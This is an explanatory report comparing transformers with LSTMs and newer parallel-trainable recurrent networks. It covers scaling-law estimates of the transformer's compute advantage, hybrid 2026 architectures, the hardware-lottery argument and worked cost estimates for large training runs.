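When the transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM's has to rise about 24-fold to match its performance, so the ratio between the two becomes 2.4 times as large. If the exponents were equal, the ratio would be the same at every scale.

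The steeper curve seems to come from the transformer design rather than later refinements. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components, and its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's.

If the curves continue in the same way, an LSTM would need about 77 times as much compute as an early-style transformer at the scale of notable models in 2017, and 352 times as much at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The 352 figure assumes that developers divide compute between model size and training text by a rule from Kaplan and colleagues, which later research found inefficient. A better division contributes a further factor of 3.7 and the remaining changes a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers makes up 72 per cent of that total. Because the gap grows with compute,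 the move favours developers with large budgets.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The study measured the growing gap only for very small models. In a newsletter article about an earlier version of the study, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, objected to extending the curves by five orders of magnitude from one set of experiments. That earlier version also showed the gap widening, from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOPs to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

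Small changes in the exponents have a large effect over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction while keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs the same. The total gain, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error in each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, much smaller than the variation they tested. The greater uncertainty is whether someone could train a better LSTM.

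Gundlach and colleagues used the same method to find good learning rates, which set the size of the weight adjustments, for the transformer and the LSTM. They took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study, but its recommended amount of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, worked poorly on their data. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it, so they removed it. Other settings may have similar effects that nobody has looked for. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

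The LSTMs also had only one layer, because two-layer versions did worse at the sizes in the study and improved more slowly with compute. One layer may not remain the best choice for a network thousands of times larger. The study also left out later recurrent designs.

The sizes of the networks are another reason for caution. The largest LSTM had 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Of its 20.5 million weights, 19.3 million were in the table that converts tokens into numbers, which the network also uses to score possible next tokens. Only about 1.2 million were in the recurrent layer, so most of the arithmetic went into scoring the vocabulary. In a very large LSTM, most of the arithmetic would take place in the recurrent layer, and the loss might fall at a different rate.

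The length of the texts could have affected the result in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues used stretches of 128 tokens, too short for the transformer to benefit much from distant context. But they cut off the LSTM's training signal after 32 tokens, although the LSTMs in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues kept improving beyond that point.

### Estimates from published results

Gundlach and colleagues cite two other estimates, both based on previously published results, as roughly in line with their own figure of 77 times. Ho and colleagues estimated 60 times, and Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated 20 to 50 times in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Neither estimate comes from a direct comparison between a transformer and an LSTM language model.

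Ho and colleagues appear to quote the 60-fold figure from earlier work. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 recurrent translation system to reach the same quality. It needed 9 times less than GNMT, which was only a year older than the transformer, so much of the 61-fold difference may reflect improvements to recurrent systems between 2014 and 2016. Both calculations rely in part on the 2017 training estimates, which measure chip time rather than arithmetic.

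Sanderson and colleagues took their range directly from the 2017 table. They divided the training compute of the ConvS2S ensembles by that of the transformers, which gives 23 for English-German and 52 for English-French. (They label the first figure English-French by mistake.) The older system in both cases is therefore an ensemble of convolutional networks, which took eight times as much compute to train as a single ConvS2S network. Compared with the single network, the factors are 2.9 and 6.5. These lower figures probably understate the gain, because a single ConvS2S network also translated less well. But combining several networks takes a lot of compute, and there may have been ways to improve a translation that took less.

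Ho and colleagues' own estimate is much lower, at 7.2 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They collected published test results for 103 transformers and 127 other language models, mostly recurrent, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights, the amount of training text and the year, with an extra factor for transformers. The transformers' avoidable error was 4.6 per cent lower than the other models'. Because error falls slowly as compute grows, the other models would need several times more compute to close this small gap.

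Their formula uses the same exponents for every kind of network, so the estimated gain can grow only slightly with compute. It rises from 6.6 times at 10²² FLOPs to 7.2 times at 10²⁵. With the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues, the gain would grow about 15-fold over that range. This difference in assumptions probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

The published results also come from models that differed in training data, testing method and context length, which a controlled experiment would hold constant. Ho and colleagues did not adjust for context length, and note that longer texts might show a larger advantage for the transformer. They also note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. This is consistent with the curves from Gundlach and colleagues, which meet at around 10¹³ FLOPs if extended to smaller amounts of compute.

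There is good evidence that transformers have an advantage at large scale, since every method of comparison shows one, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of today's models for comparison, so a factor of several hundred is a projection.

### What equal FLOPs leave out

Ho, Gundlach and their colleagues compare networks by the number of FLOPs they need. Their estimates therefore measure how much a network learns per operation and leave out the benefit of running many operations in parallel.

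The transformer's higher chip utilisation adds to its saving in FLOPs. Suppose an LSTM needs 29 times as many FLOPs as a transformer, and its chips run at 20 per cent utilisation while the transformer's run at 40 per cent. The LSTM then needs 58 times as much chip time and, at the same rental price, costs 58 times as much. If the developer cannot spread the work over more chips, training also takes 58 times as long.

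The usual explanation is that parallel training made large models affordable. These experiments point to a second cause, unrelated to keeping chips busy. Even on a chip that ran both networks equally well, a developer planning a large model would have had good reason to choose the transformer. The two causes are hard to separate in the historical record because developers got both advantages when they switched.

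### Progress since the switch

An experiment published in September 2026 compared better training text with better model recipes as sources of progress after developers had adopted the transformer. A recipe includes the details of the architecture, the optimiser and the training settings. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly published recipe and one public text collection, with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. They trained models on different combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs for each model. They could not compare the models by loss because some texts are easier to predict than others, so they used ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

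At the largest budget, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times more compute, and the improvement in recipes to using 3.7 times more. As in the ablations, the two gains did not fully multiply. Changing both was equivalent to about 15 times more compute in total, or 1.57 times more per year, rather than the 44 times given by multiplying the separate gains.

The measured gain from better training text depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than those trained on the 2019 collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the tests are closer to web prose. Drawing on other research, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data gives at most about a threefold gain. Careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have more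 room to learn from mixed material.

Every recipe in the experiment was a transformer, including the one from 2019, so the baseline already included whatever developers gained by giving up LSTMs. The factor of 3.7 covers only later changes and does not show that architecture matters little. It is consistent with the modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for such changes.

Gundlach and colleagues, who ran the September experiment, also warn against using their figures to measure the value of work on models. They think this work contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow to finish. Many changes to the architecture and the software solved such problems without reducing the number of FLOPs needed for a given result. One example they give is FlashAttention, which computes attention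 faster with the same number of FLOPs.

Ho and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the transformer itself. If it gave developers a convenient way to use far more compute, it also deserves credit for some of the progress from larger training runs, and a comparison at equal FLOPs understates its contribution.

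## Experiments that train recurrent networks in parallel

The transformer combines parallel training with self-attention. Researchers have since built recurrent networks that also train in parallel, and comparing these with transformers helps to separate the effects of the two features. If the recurrent networks perform as well, large language models may have needed only a design that suits GPUs, not the transformer in particular.

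### The parallel scan

The chain of states in an LSTM is hard to shorten because each step passes the previous state through a non-linear function. Without that function, the recurrence is linear:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the input from token *t*, and *a*ₜ sets how much of the old state to keep. Both may depend on the token, but not on the state. Two steps then merge into one step of the same form:

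*h*₂ = *a*₂(*a*₁*h*₀ + *x*₁) + *x*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*x*₁ + *x*₂)

The software can work out both brackets before it knows *h*₀. Merging is also associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference. When the software merges steps 1 to 3, it gets the same result whether it starts with 1 and 2 or with 2 and 3. A chip can therefore start merging everywhere in the text at once. Computer scientists call this procedure a parallel scan.

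Eight positions take three rounds. Each position merges its result with the result one place earlier in round 1, two places earlier in round 2 and four places earlier in round 3. The table lists the steps each result covers.

| Position | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 4–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
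| 6 | 5–6 | 3–6 | 1–6 |
| 7 | 6–7 | 4–7 | 1–7 |
| 8 | 7–8 | 5–8 | 1–8 |

When the result at a position covers every step back to step 1, it gives the state at that position. Each round doubles the number of steps a result can cover, so *n* positions take about log₂ *n* rounds, or 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens.

This version needs more arithmetic than a simple loop, with 17 merges for eight positions instead of seven. Its total work for *n* positions grows as *n* log₂ *n*, according to *SSM-RDU* (2025), a paper on a chip design for such networks. Other versions take about twice as many rounds but keep the work proportional to *n*.

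In a real network, the state consists of thousands of numbers and *a*ₜ is a matrix. Merging two steps means multiplying two matrices, which with 4,096 units takes 4,096 times as much arithmetic as computing one step. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, avoided this extra arithmetic by using only diagonal matrices, so that each number in the state depends on its own previous value but not on the previous values of the others. Many later designs have a similar restriction.

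### State-space models and linear attention

State-space models take their equations from the study of physical systems that change over time. The best known is *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), in which each token influences what the state keeps and what it drops. Mamba computes the recurrence with a parallel scan. To save memory, the software combines several operations into one, so the full state stays in the chip's small, fast memory, and it recomputes intermediate results for the backward pass instead of storing them. The layer then needs no more memory than a transformer layer with FlashAttention.

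Linear attention arrives at a linear recurrence by simplifying the transformer. Without the softmax, attention at position *t* is a sum of the values *v*ₛ, each multiplied by the match between its key *k*ₛ and the query *q*ₜ. Since the query is the same in every term, the network can add up the keys and values first and apply the query afterwards:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ, with output *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

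*S*ₜ is a matrix of fixed size, so this form of attention is also a recurrent network. Newer versions let old content fade, or erase the value stored for a key before writing a new one.

Loo and colleagues explain that the software often divides the text into chunks. It processes all tokens within a chunk through matrix multiplications and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens takes 64 sequential steps.

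### ParaRNN and non-linear recurrence

Linear recurrence limits what a network can compute. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether single-layer networks could tell if a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A transformer was right 53 per cent of the time and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, 51 per cent, which is close to guessing. Two networks with non-linear recurrence were always right.

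The researchers, who work at Apple, found a way to train such non-linear networks in parallel. They treat all the states of a text as unknowns in one system of equations, *h*ₜ − *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) = 0 for every position *t*, and solve it by Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step:

1. The software guesses every state at once, as if each token were the first in the text.
2. It computes the error at each position, *r*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) − *h*ₜ. All positions can do this at the same time because the guesses are already there.
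3. It replaces *f* by a linear approximation near the guess. The corrections δₜ then follow δₜ = *J*ₜ δₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ, where *J*ₜ holds the derivatives of *h*ₜ with respect to *h*ₜ₋₁. This is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can solve it.
4. It adds the corrections to the guesses and starts again from step 2.

In general, the method is guaranteed to reach the correct answer only after as many repetitions as the text has tokens, which would be slower than the ordinary loop. For the networks in ParaRNN, three repetitions were enough, both before and after training. A text of 4,096 tokens then takes about 36 rounds of merging. The backward pass needs only one scan, because the recurrence for the gradient is linear in any recurrent network.

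Danieli and colleagues had to change the networks to make the scan practical. They started from the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler network of the same kind, and replaced the full matrices that multiply the old state with diagonal ones. In an LSTM layer with 4,096 units, this cuts the recurrent weights from 67 million to about 20,000. The units no longer affect each other within the recurrence, so the feed-forward layers that follow have to combine information across them. Danieli and colleagues also merged two of the LSTM's gates and limited the magnitude of the recurrent weights to keep the states from overflowing.

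The parallel method ran up to 665 times faster than a naive sequential loop over the tokens, though well-tuned LSTM software would narrow that gap. The times for whole training steps are more useful to a developer. With 7 billion weights, a step took 520 milliseconds for a transformer, 613 for the GRU model and 715 for the LSTM model, so the recurrent models took less than 40 per cent longer.

Danieli and colleagues compared the trained models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

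| Weights | Transformer | Adapted LSTM | Adapted GRU | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The adapted networks began behind the transformer but overtook it as the models grew, whereas in the older experiments with ordinary LSTMs, the transformer's lead grew with compute. These results are compatible because the two kinds of recurrent network are built very differently. Danieli and colleagues took a modern transformer and replaced only its attention, so their largest models have 32 layers, with feed-forward networks and shortcut connections between them. The older experiments used single-layer LSTMs. Much of the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM may therefore come from parts other than attention.

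Lower perplexity did not always bring better answers. At 2.9 billion weights, the adapted LSTM had slightly lower perplexity than the transformer but scored 24 per cent on a set of difficult school science questions, compared with the transformer's 31 per cent. The training texts were only 2,048 tokens long, a mild test for a network that has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size state. Mamba-2 did best at every size, so non-linear recurrence showed no benefit on ordinary text.

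*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) avoids the chain of states. A transformer first learns to compress the text so far into a memory from which another network can predict what follows. The recurrent network then learns to produce the transformer's memory at each position from its memory at the previous position and the next token. It can train on all positions at once. But small errors add up when the network runs on its own memories, and correcting them takes a further, sequential phase of training. The method has worked only in small experiments, such as predicting simple children's stories letter by letter, and it failed on ordinary stacked LSTMs and GRUs. It also relies on a transformer as the teacher, so it isn't evidence that developers could have done without transformers.

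### The xLSTM scaling study

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with 80 million to 7 billion weights, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM is an "extended" LSTM with two variants. The study used the one with a linear recurrence and a matrix memory, which is closer to linear attention than to the original LSTM.

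The best xLSTM model had a lower loss than the best transformer at every level of compute in the study, up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Beck and colleagues suggest that this is because recurrence takes less arithmetic than attention on long texts, so the same amount of compute can train a larger xLSTM. Most of their texts were 8,192 tokens long. When they lengthened the texts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer size fell markedly, while the best xLSTM size hardly changed.

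Some of these researchers developed the xLSTM, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. The team trained both kinds of model with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM, which may have put the transformers at a disadvantage. But the best transformer size grew with compute at the same rate as in other researchers' work, so the transformers do not seem to have been badly trained. They followed the design of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The study did not include hybrids or test the models on practical tasks, and it compared FLOPs rather than training time. Even so, it covers a far wider range of compute than the LSTM experiments, and it makes it hard to argue that good language models require softmax attention in every layer.

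### Hybrid models in 2026

In several of the largest open-weight models, most layers are now recurrent and a minority use attention. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Kimi (2026). Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 layers with a form of linear attention and 24 with full attention. An update in November kept all 69 and reduced the computation in the other 24 by limiting each position to looking up at most 2,048 earlier ones.

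The following figures come from that count and from an overview by Raschka, in *hybrid attention*. They include only the layers that carry information between positions.

| Model | Developer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | 45 | 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 40 | 8 |

NVIDIA extended the Nemotron design to 550 billion weights in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and followed it in October with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

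These models show that recurrent layers work at very large scale, but not how much they contribute. Kimi reports that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that figure also includes better data and changes to other parts of the network. Recurrent layers also appeal to developers because they need less memory when the model generates text.

All three developers still keep some attention because, as Raschka explains, attention lets a model go back to an individual token. For example, the model can look up and repeat a serial number from 50,000 tokens earlier, even if nothing marked the number as important when it first appeared.

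### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software rather than because they are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at large matrix multiplications. Progress came when researchers began to use GPUs, which engineers had built for graphics. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

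Hooker also applies her argument to ideas that fail to catch on. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. She adds that chip makers prefer to design for models that already sell, so an unusual idea becomes more expensive to try with each generation of chips.

The transformer's displacement of recurrent networks looks like a good example of Hooker's argument, though she does not discuss it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to today's models and warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect designs that might be better in the long run.

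The newer recurrent networks partly support Hooker's lottery argument. They reach a similar loss to transformers on the same GPUs, so the transformer's success over the LSTM does not prove that recurrence is a bad idea. The changes were mainly to the software and the networks themselves, and Hooker counts software as part of the lottery. But recurrence returned only in forms that suit GPUs. Designers removed the full recurrent matrix, and most also removed the non-linear step. Nobody has shown that the original LSTM can compete at this scale.

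Hybrid models are harder to explain by the hardware lottery alone. Their developers have efficient recurrent layers and the software to run them, yet they still accept the extra computation of attention in about every fourth layer. This suggests that attention is useful in itself, not only because it runs well on the chip.

### What was possible in 2017

The algorithm needed to train linear recurrent networks in parallel already existed when the transformer appeared. Guy Blelloch had shown in 1990 that a parallel scan can compute linear recurrences. Martin and Cundy published their GPU version in September 2017 and tested it on several linear recurrent networks that others had recently proposed.

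Their results also show why few people would have seen a need for the scan. On a single sequence of 65,536 steps, it was about 40 times faster than a serial program, but on 256 steps it was slower. In complete networks, with memory use held constant, it made training on sequences of 4,096 steps at most 1.4 times faster. It would not have sped up translation, the transformer's first task, because the sentences are only a few dozen tokens long. Some of the linear networks were reportedly ten times faster than NVIDIA's LSTM software even without a scan.

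So a developer in 2017 could have chosen a recurrent network that trained quickly. The recent experiments cannot show whether it would have kept improving with scale. Danieli and colleagues used a transformer's layer structure, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and text, and H100 chips. Combining Newton's method with a scan in neural networks dates from 2023, as does Mamba. These results show what recurrent networks can do with methods that researchers largely worked out on transformers after 2017. Hooker notes how hard it is to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

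How much credit parallel training deserves depends on whether a linear recurrent network could have taken the transformer's place. If it could, the usual account is right to stress parallel training, and large models might have become affordable without attention. If not, parallel training alone was not enough. A more direct test would compare the linear recurrent networks of 2017 with the original transformer at several scales, using only that year's optimisers and training settings.

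## What records of large training runs show about cost

Nobody has run such a comparison at the scale of a commercial model, but developers have published how many chips and hours they used to train their transformers, and sometimes the price. These figures show what a large run costs and make it possible to estimate how long the same run would take with a network that reads each text in order.

### How developers divide a run over thousands of chips

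Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an H100 chip. Developers therefore divide the model and the text among many chips, usually in several ways at once.

Data parallelism gives different texts to different copies of the model. Each copy computes its own gradient, and after every batch the chips average the gradients so that all copies change their weights in the same way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a common variant in which each chip stores only a share of the weights and must fetch the rest from other chips shortly before a layer uses them.

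Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within a layer among chips. Each chip multiplies by its own part, and the chips then add up their partial results. They usually do this addition twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so developers use tensor parallelism only between chips with very fast links. Meta used groups of eight chips in the same server, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling such systems.

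Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 405B as having 126 layers and representing each token by 16,384 numbers. When a group finishes its layers, it sends those numbers to the next group, and the gradients later come back through the groups in reverse order. This takes little communication, but the last groups are idle until the first texts reach them.

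Context parallelism splits a long text into segments and spreads them across chips. Most parts of a layer process each position separately, so the chips don't need to exchange data, but attention has to compare positions on different chips. In one version, the chips swap data before attention so that each holds all positions for part of the calculation, then swap back afterwards.

Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small feed-forward networks called experts and use only a few for each token. Each chip holds different experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the chips send each token's numbers to the chips with the chosen experts and then collect the results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that these exchanges take less time than the layer's arithmetic, so the software can hide the exchange time by doing both at once.

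In a transformer, all these exchanges happen once per batch, per layer or per group of layers, rather than separately for each position in the text, so the communication overhead stays manageable. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that using 32 times as many processor units on the Aurora supercomputer, 12,288 instead of 384, made training about 29 times as fast, which is an efficiency of about 90 per cent. Meta's utilisation fell only from 43 to 41 per cent when it doubled its chips to about 16,000 and kept the batch size the same, which left each copy of the model with fewer texts to work on.

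### From operations to dollars

A simple rule gives the computation for a training run:

*C* = 6*ND*

*C* is the number of FLOPs, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each token needs two operations per weight. The backward pass takes twice as many, because it computes one gradient for each layer's inputs and another for its weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* includes only the active weights used for a given token. The rule leaves out the operations that compute attention scores and weighted averages.

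Epoch AI converts FLOPs into money with the formula

cost = *C* / (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where the peak rate is in FLOPs per second. Utilisation here counts only the operations that the model needs. Chips often repeat some calculations to save memory, and this work adds to the bill without counting as progress. In one run on 6,144 Google chips, which *MLSYSIM* uses as a test case, the chips reached 57.8 per cent of their peak rate, but only 46.2 per cent without the repeated work.

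Runs also lose time to failures and slowdowns. Developers call the share of time that remains goodput, and the cost formula also has to divide by it.

The design that needs the fewest FLOPs may not be the cheapest, because utilisation varies between designs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) compares its final design with one that has experts in every layer. The alternative reached the same quality with about 3 per cent fewer FLOPs but took about 22 per cent longer. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found a similar reversal among four real training runs, where the best configuration by FLOPs was no longer ahead once the researchers accounted for utilisation.

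### A worked example from 2026

Microsoft AI's report is detailed enough to follow a training run from start to finish. Its base model, MAI-Base-1, has 962 billion weights, of which 34.7 billion are active, and it trained on 30 trillion tokens. Microsoft used 8,192 GB200 chips in racks of 64. Within a rack, each chip held 8 of the 512 experts in a layer, and different racks processed different texts.

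The rule gives 6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.25 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Attention adds about 8 per cent, bringing the total to 6.76 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. It would add more, but five out of six layers attend to only the previous 512 tokens.

A GB200 peaks at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in the 16-bit format, and Microsoft reached about 20 per cent of that, or 5 × 10¹⁴. Dividing the total computation by this rate gives 3.76 million chip-hours, or 459 hours on 8,192 chips. At the reported goodput of 90 per cent, the run takes 510 hours (about three weeks), or 4.18 million chip-hours.

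This matches Microsoft's figures. Microsoft reports 51 hours of overhead, 10 per cent of 510 hours, and Lockwood infers the same total in notes on the model. The overhead included the equivalent of 18 hours lost to reduced speed, 14 hours when the run was stopped and 6.5 hours spent repeating lost work.

Microsoft AI gives no price. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $17 million, and each $1 change in the hourly price would change the total by about $4.2 million. This estimate excludes another 3.55 trillion tokens of training on longer texts, the later training in reasoning, and the four earlier generations of the design.

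### Reported runs from 2017 to 2026

The table compares MAI-Base-1 with earlier runs. The figures for 2017 and 2019 come from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), and those for DeepSeek-V3 come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Sanderson and colleagues cite the chip-hours for Llama 3.1. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe Trinity Large, an open-weight model, in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. The hours for Trinity Large are calculated from the 33 days of training reported in Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*.

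| Model | Year | Chips | Chip-hours | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger 2017 transformer | 2017 | 8 P100 | 672 | not reported |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 5,376 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 30.8 million | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 2.8 million | about 35% (calculated) |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 2,048 B300 | 1.6 million | about 9% (calculated) |
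| MAI-Base-1 | 2026 | 8,192 GB200 | 4.2 million | about 20% |

The calculated figures use the rule and each chip's 16-bit peak rate. The calculation for Trinity Large assumes that a B300 has the same peak rate as a GB200, and it includes any interruptions.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, is missing from the table because the available cost figures are estimates from outside the company. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives a range of $4 million to $5 million.

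DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. Most of this difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights, about 11 times as many, and its training took about 11 times as many chip-hours.

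DeepSeek's figure covers the final run but not the earlier research and trial runs, which can cost more. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases that conclusion on estimates for OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

Utilisation has fallen as chips have become faster. MAI-Base-1, trained on GB200s, got about 500 trillion useful operations per second out of each chip. That is only a quarter more than Llama 3.1 got from H100s, although a GB200's peak rate is two and a half times as high. This is partly because MAI-Base-1 is a mixture of experts, which does less arithmetic for the data it moves. Microsoft also gave up some speed so that it could repeat a run exactly. Utilisation can be lower still in later stages of training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that it stayed well below 10 per cent during the post-training of a smaller model. That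 model took about 250,000 A100-hours, or €500,000 at an assumed €2 per hour.

### The same run with a sequential network

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 in batches of 134 million tokens. Each batch held 8,192 texts of 16,384 tokens, one text per chip. The run took about 224,000 updates, each lasting 7.4 seconds.

With 78 layers, the same number as MAI-Base-1, the LSTM would have about 7,500 units per layer, and half of its weights would multiply the previous state. Software can combine two thirds of the arithmetic across positions, and the estimate assumes that this part runs as fast as it does in the transformer. The other third has to be done in sequence, with 16,384 steps forwards and 16,384 backwards.

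Three more assumptions concern the hardware. Each chip reads 8 trillion bytes per second from memory. Each time step has a fixed delay of 5 microseconds, which rises to 10 if eight chips share a layer, because they have to exchange results at every step.

| Network | Tokens per batch | Time per update | Whole run, without interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one text per chip | 134 million | 7.4 s | 19 days |
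| LSTM, one text per chip | 134 million | 147 s | 380 days |
| LSTM, one layer per chip | 134 million | 8 s | 21 days |
| LSTM, one layer per chip | 4 million | 3.4 s | 280 days |
| LSTM, eight chips per layer | 4 million | 0.8 s | 63 days |

If each chip runs the whole LSTM on one text, it has to read 35 gigabytes of recurrent weights for every token, which takes 4.3 milliseconds. The run takes over a year because the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time.

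A better arrangement puts each layer on its own chip. A group of 78 chips processes 78 texts together, and each chip passes its results to the next layer in blocks of 32 tokens so that all the layers can work at the same time. Each chip reads only 445 megabytes per step, which takes 56 microseconds. The LSTM finishes in 21 days, almost as fast as the transformer. The fixed delay adds only about half a day. However, each chip must store about 114 gigabytes of intermediate results, more than an H100 can hold.

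This result depends on the batch of 134 million tokens. In earlier experiments, an LSTM gained less from large batches than a transformer did, and nobody knows whether an LSTM could learn efficiently from batches that large. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run needs about 7 million updates, and reading the weights at every step makes it take 280 days. Spreading each layer over eight chips cuts the reading time to 7 microseconds, but exchanging data between the chips then takes longer than that. The exchange alone takes 27 days over the whole run, however many chips the developer buys.

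So the time steps would not have made this run impractical in 2026, as long as the LSTM could use very large batches. A larger problem is that an LSTM learns less from each operation. In the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it needed up to 29 times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same loss. At 29 times the computation, the run would take about 600 days instead of 21 and cost about half a billion dollars instead of $17 million. The factor may be higher at this scale, but nobody has trained an LSTM with 78 layers to check.

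### What else large runs needed

Parallel training gave developers a simple way to use thousands of chips without huge batches or careful scheduling of time steps. But when the transformer design became public in 2017, a run like MAI-Base-1 was still impossible for other reasons.

One change since 2017 is that chips are much faster. A GB200 can do about 260 times as many operations per second as Vaswani and colleagues assumed for each of their GPUs, partly because it works with numbers that have fewer bits. Training MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 of the 2017 chips, at the same utilisation, would take almost 14 years.

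Another was the amount of text. The larger 2017 transformer trained on 300,000 batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language, or 7.5 billion, counting repetitions. MAI-Base-1 trained on 4,000 times as many. Microsoft gathered 29.2 trillion distinct tokens from web pages, code, books and other documents, and still used its mathematical texts about five times each. The developers of Trinity Large had other models write more than 8 trillion tokens of training text, mostly by rephrasing existing documents.

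*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the publication Transformer, cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would have cost more than $100 million. In 2025, Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in data centres for AI, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion. Companies use these data centres to run models as well as to train them, so training is not the only reason for the investment.

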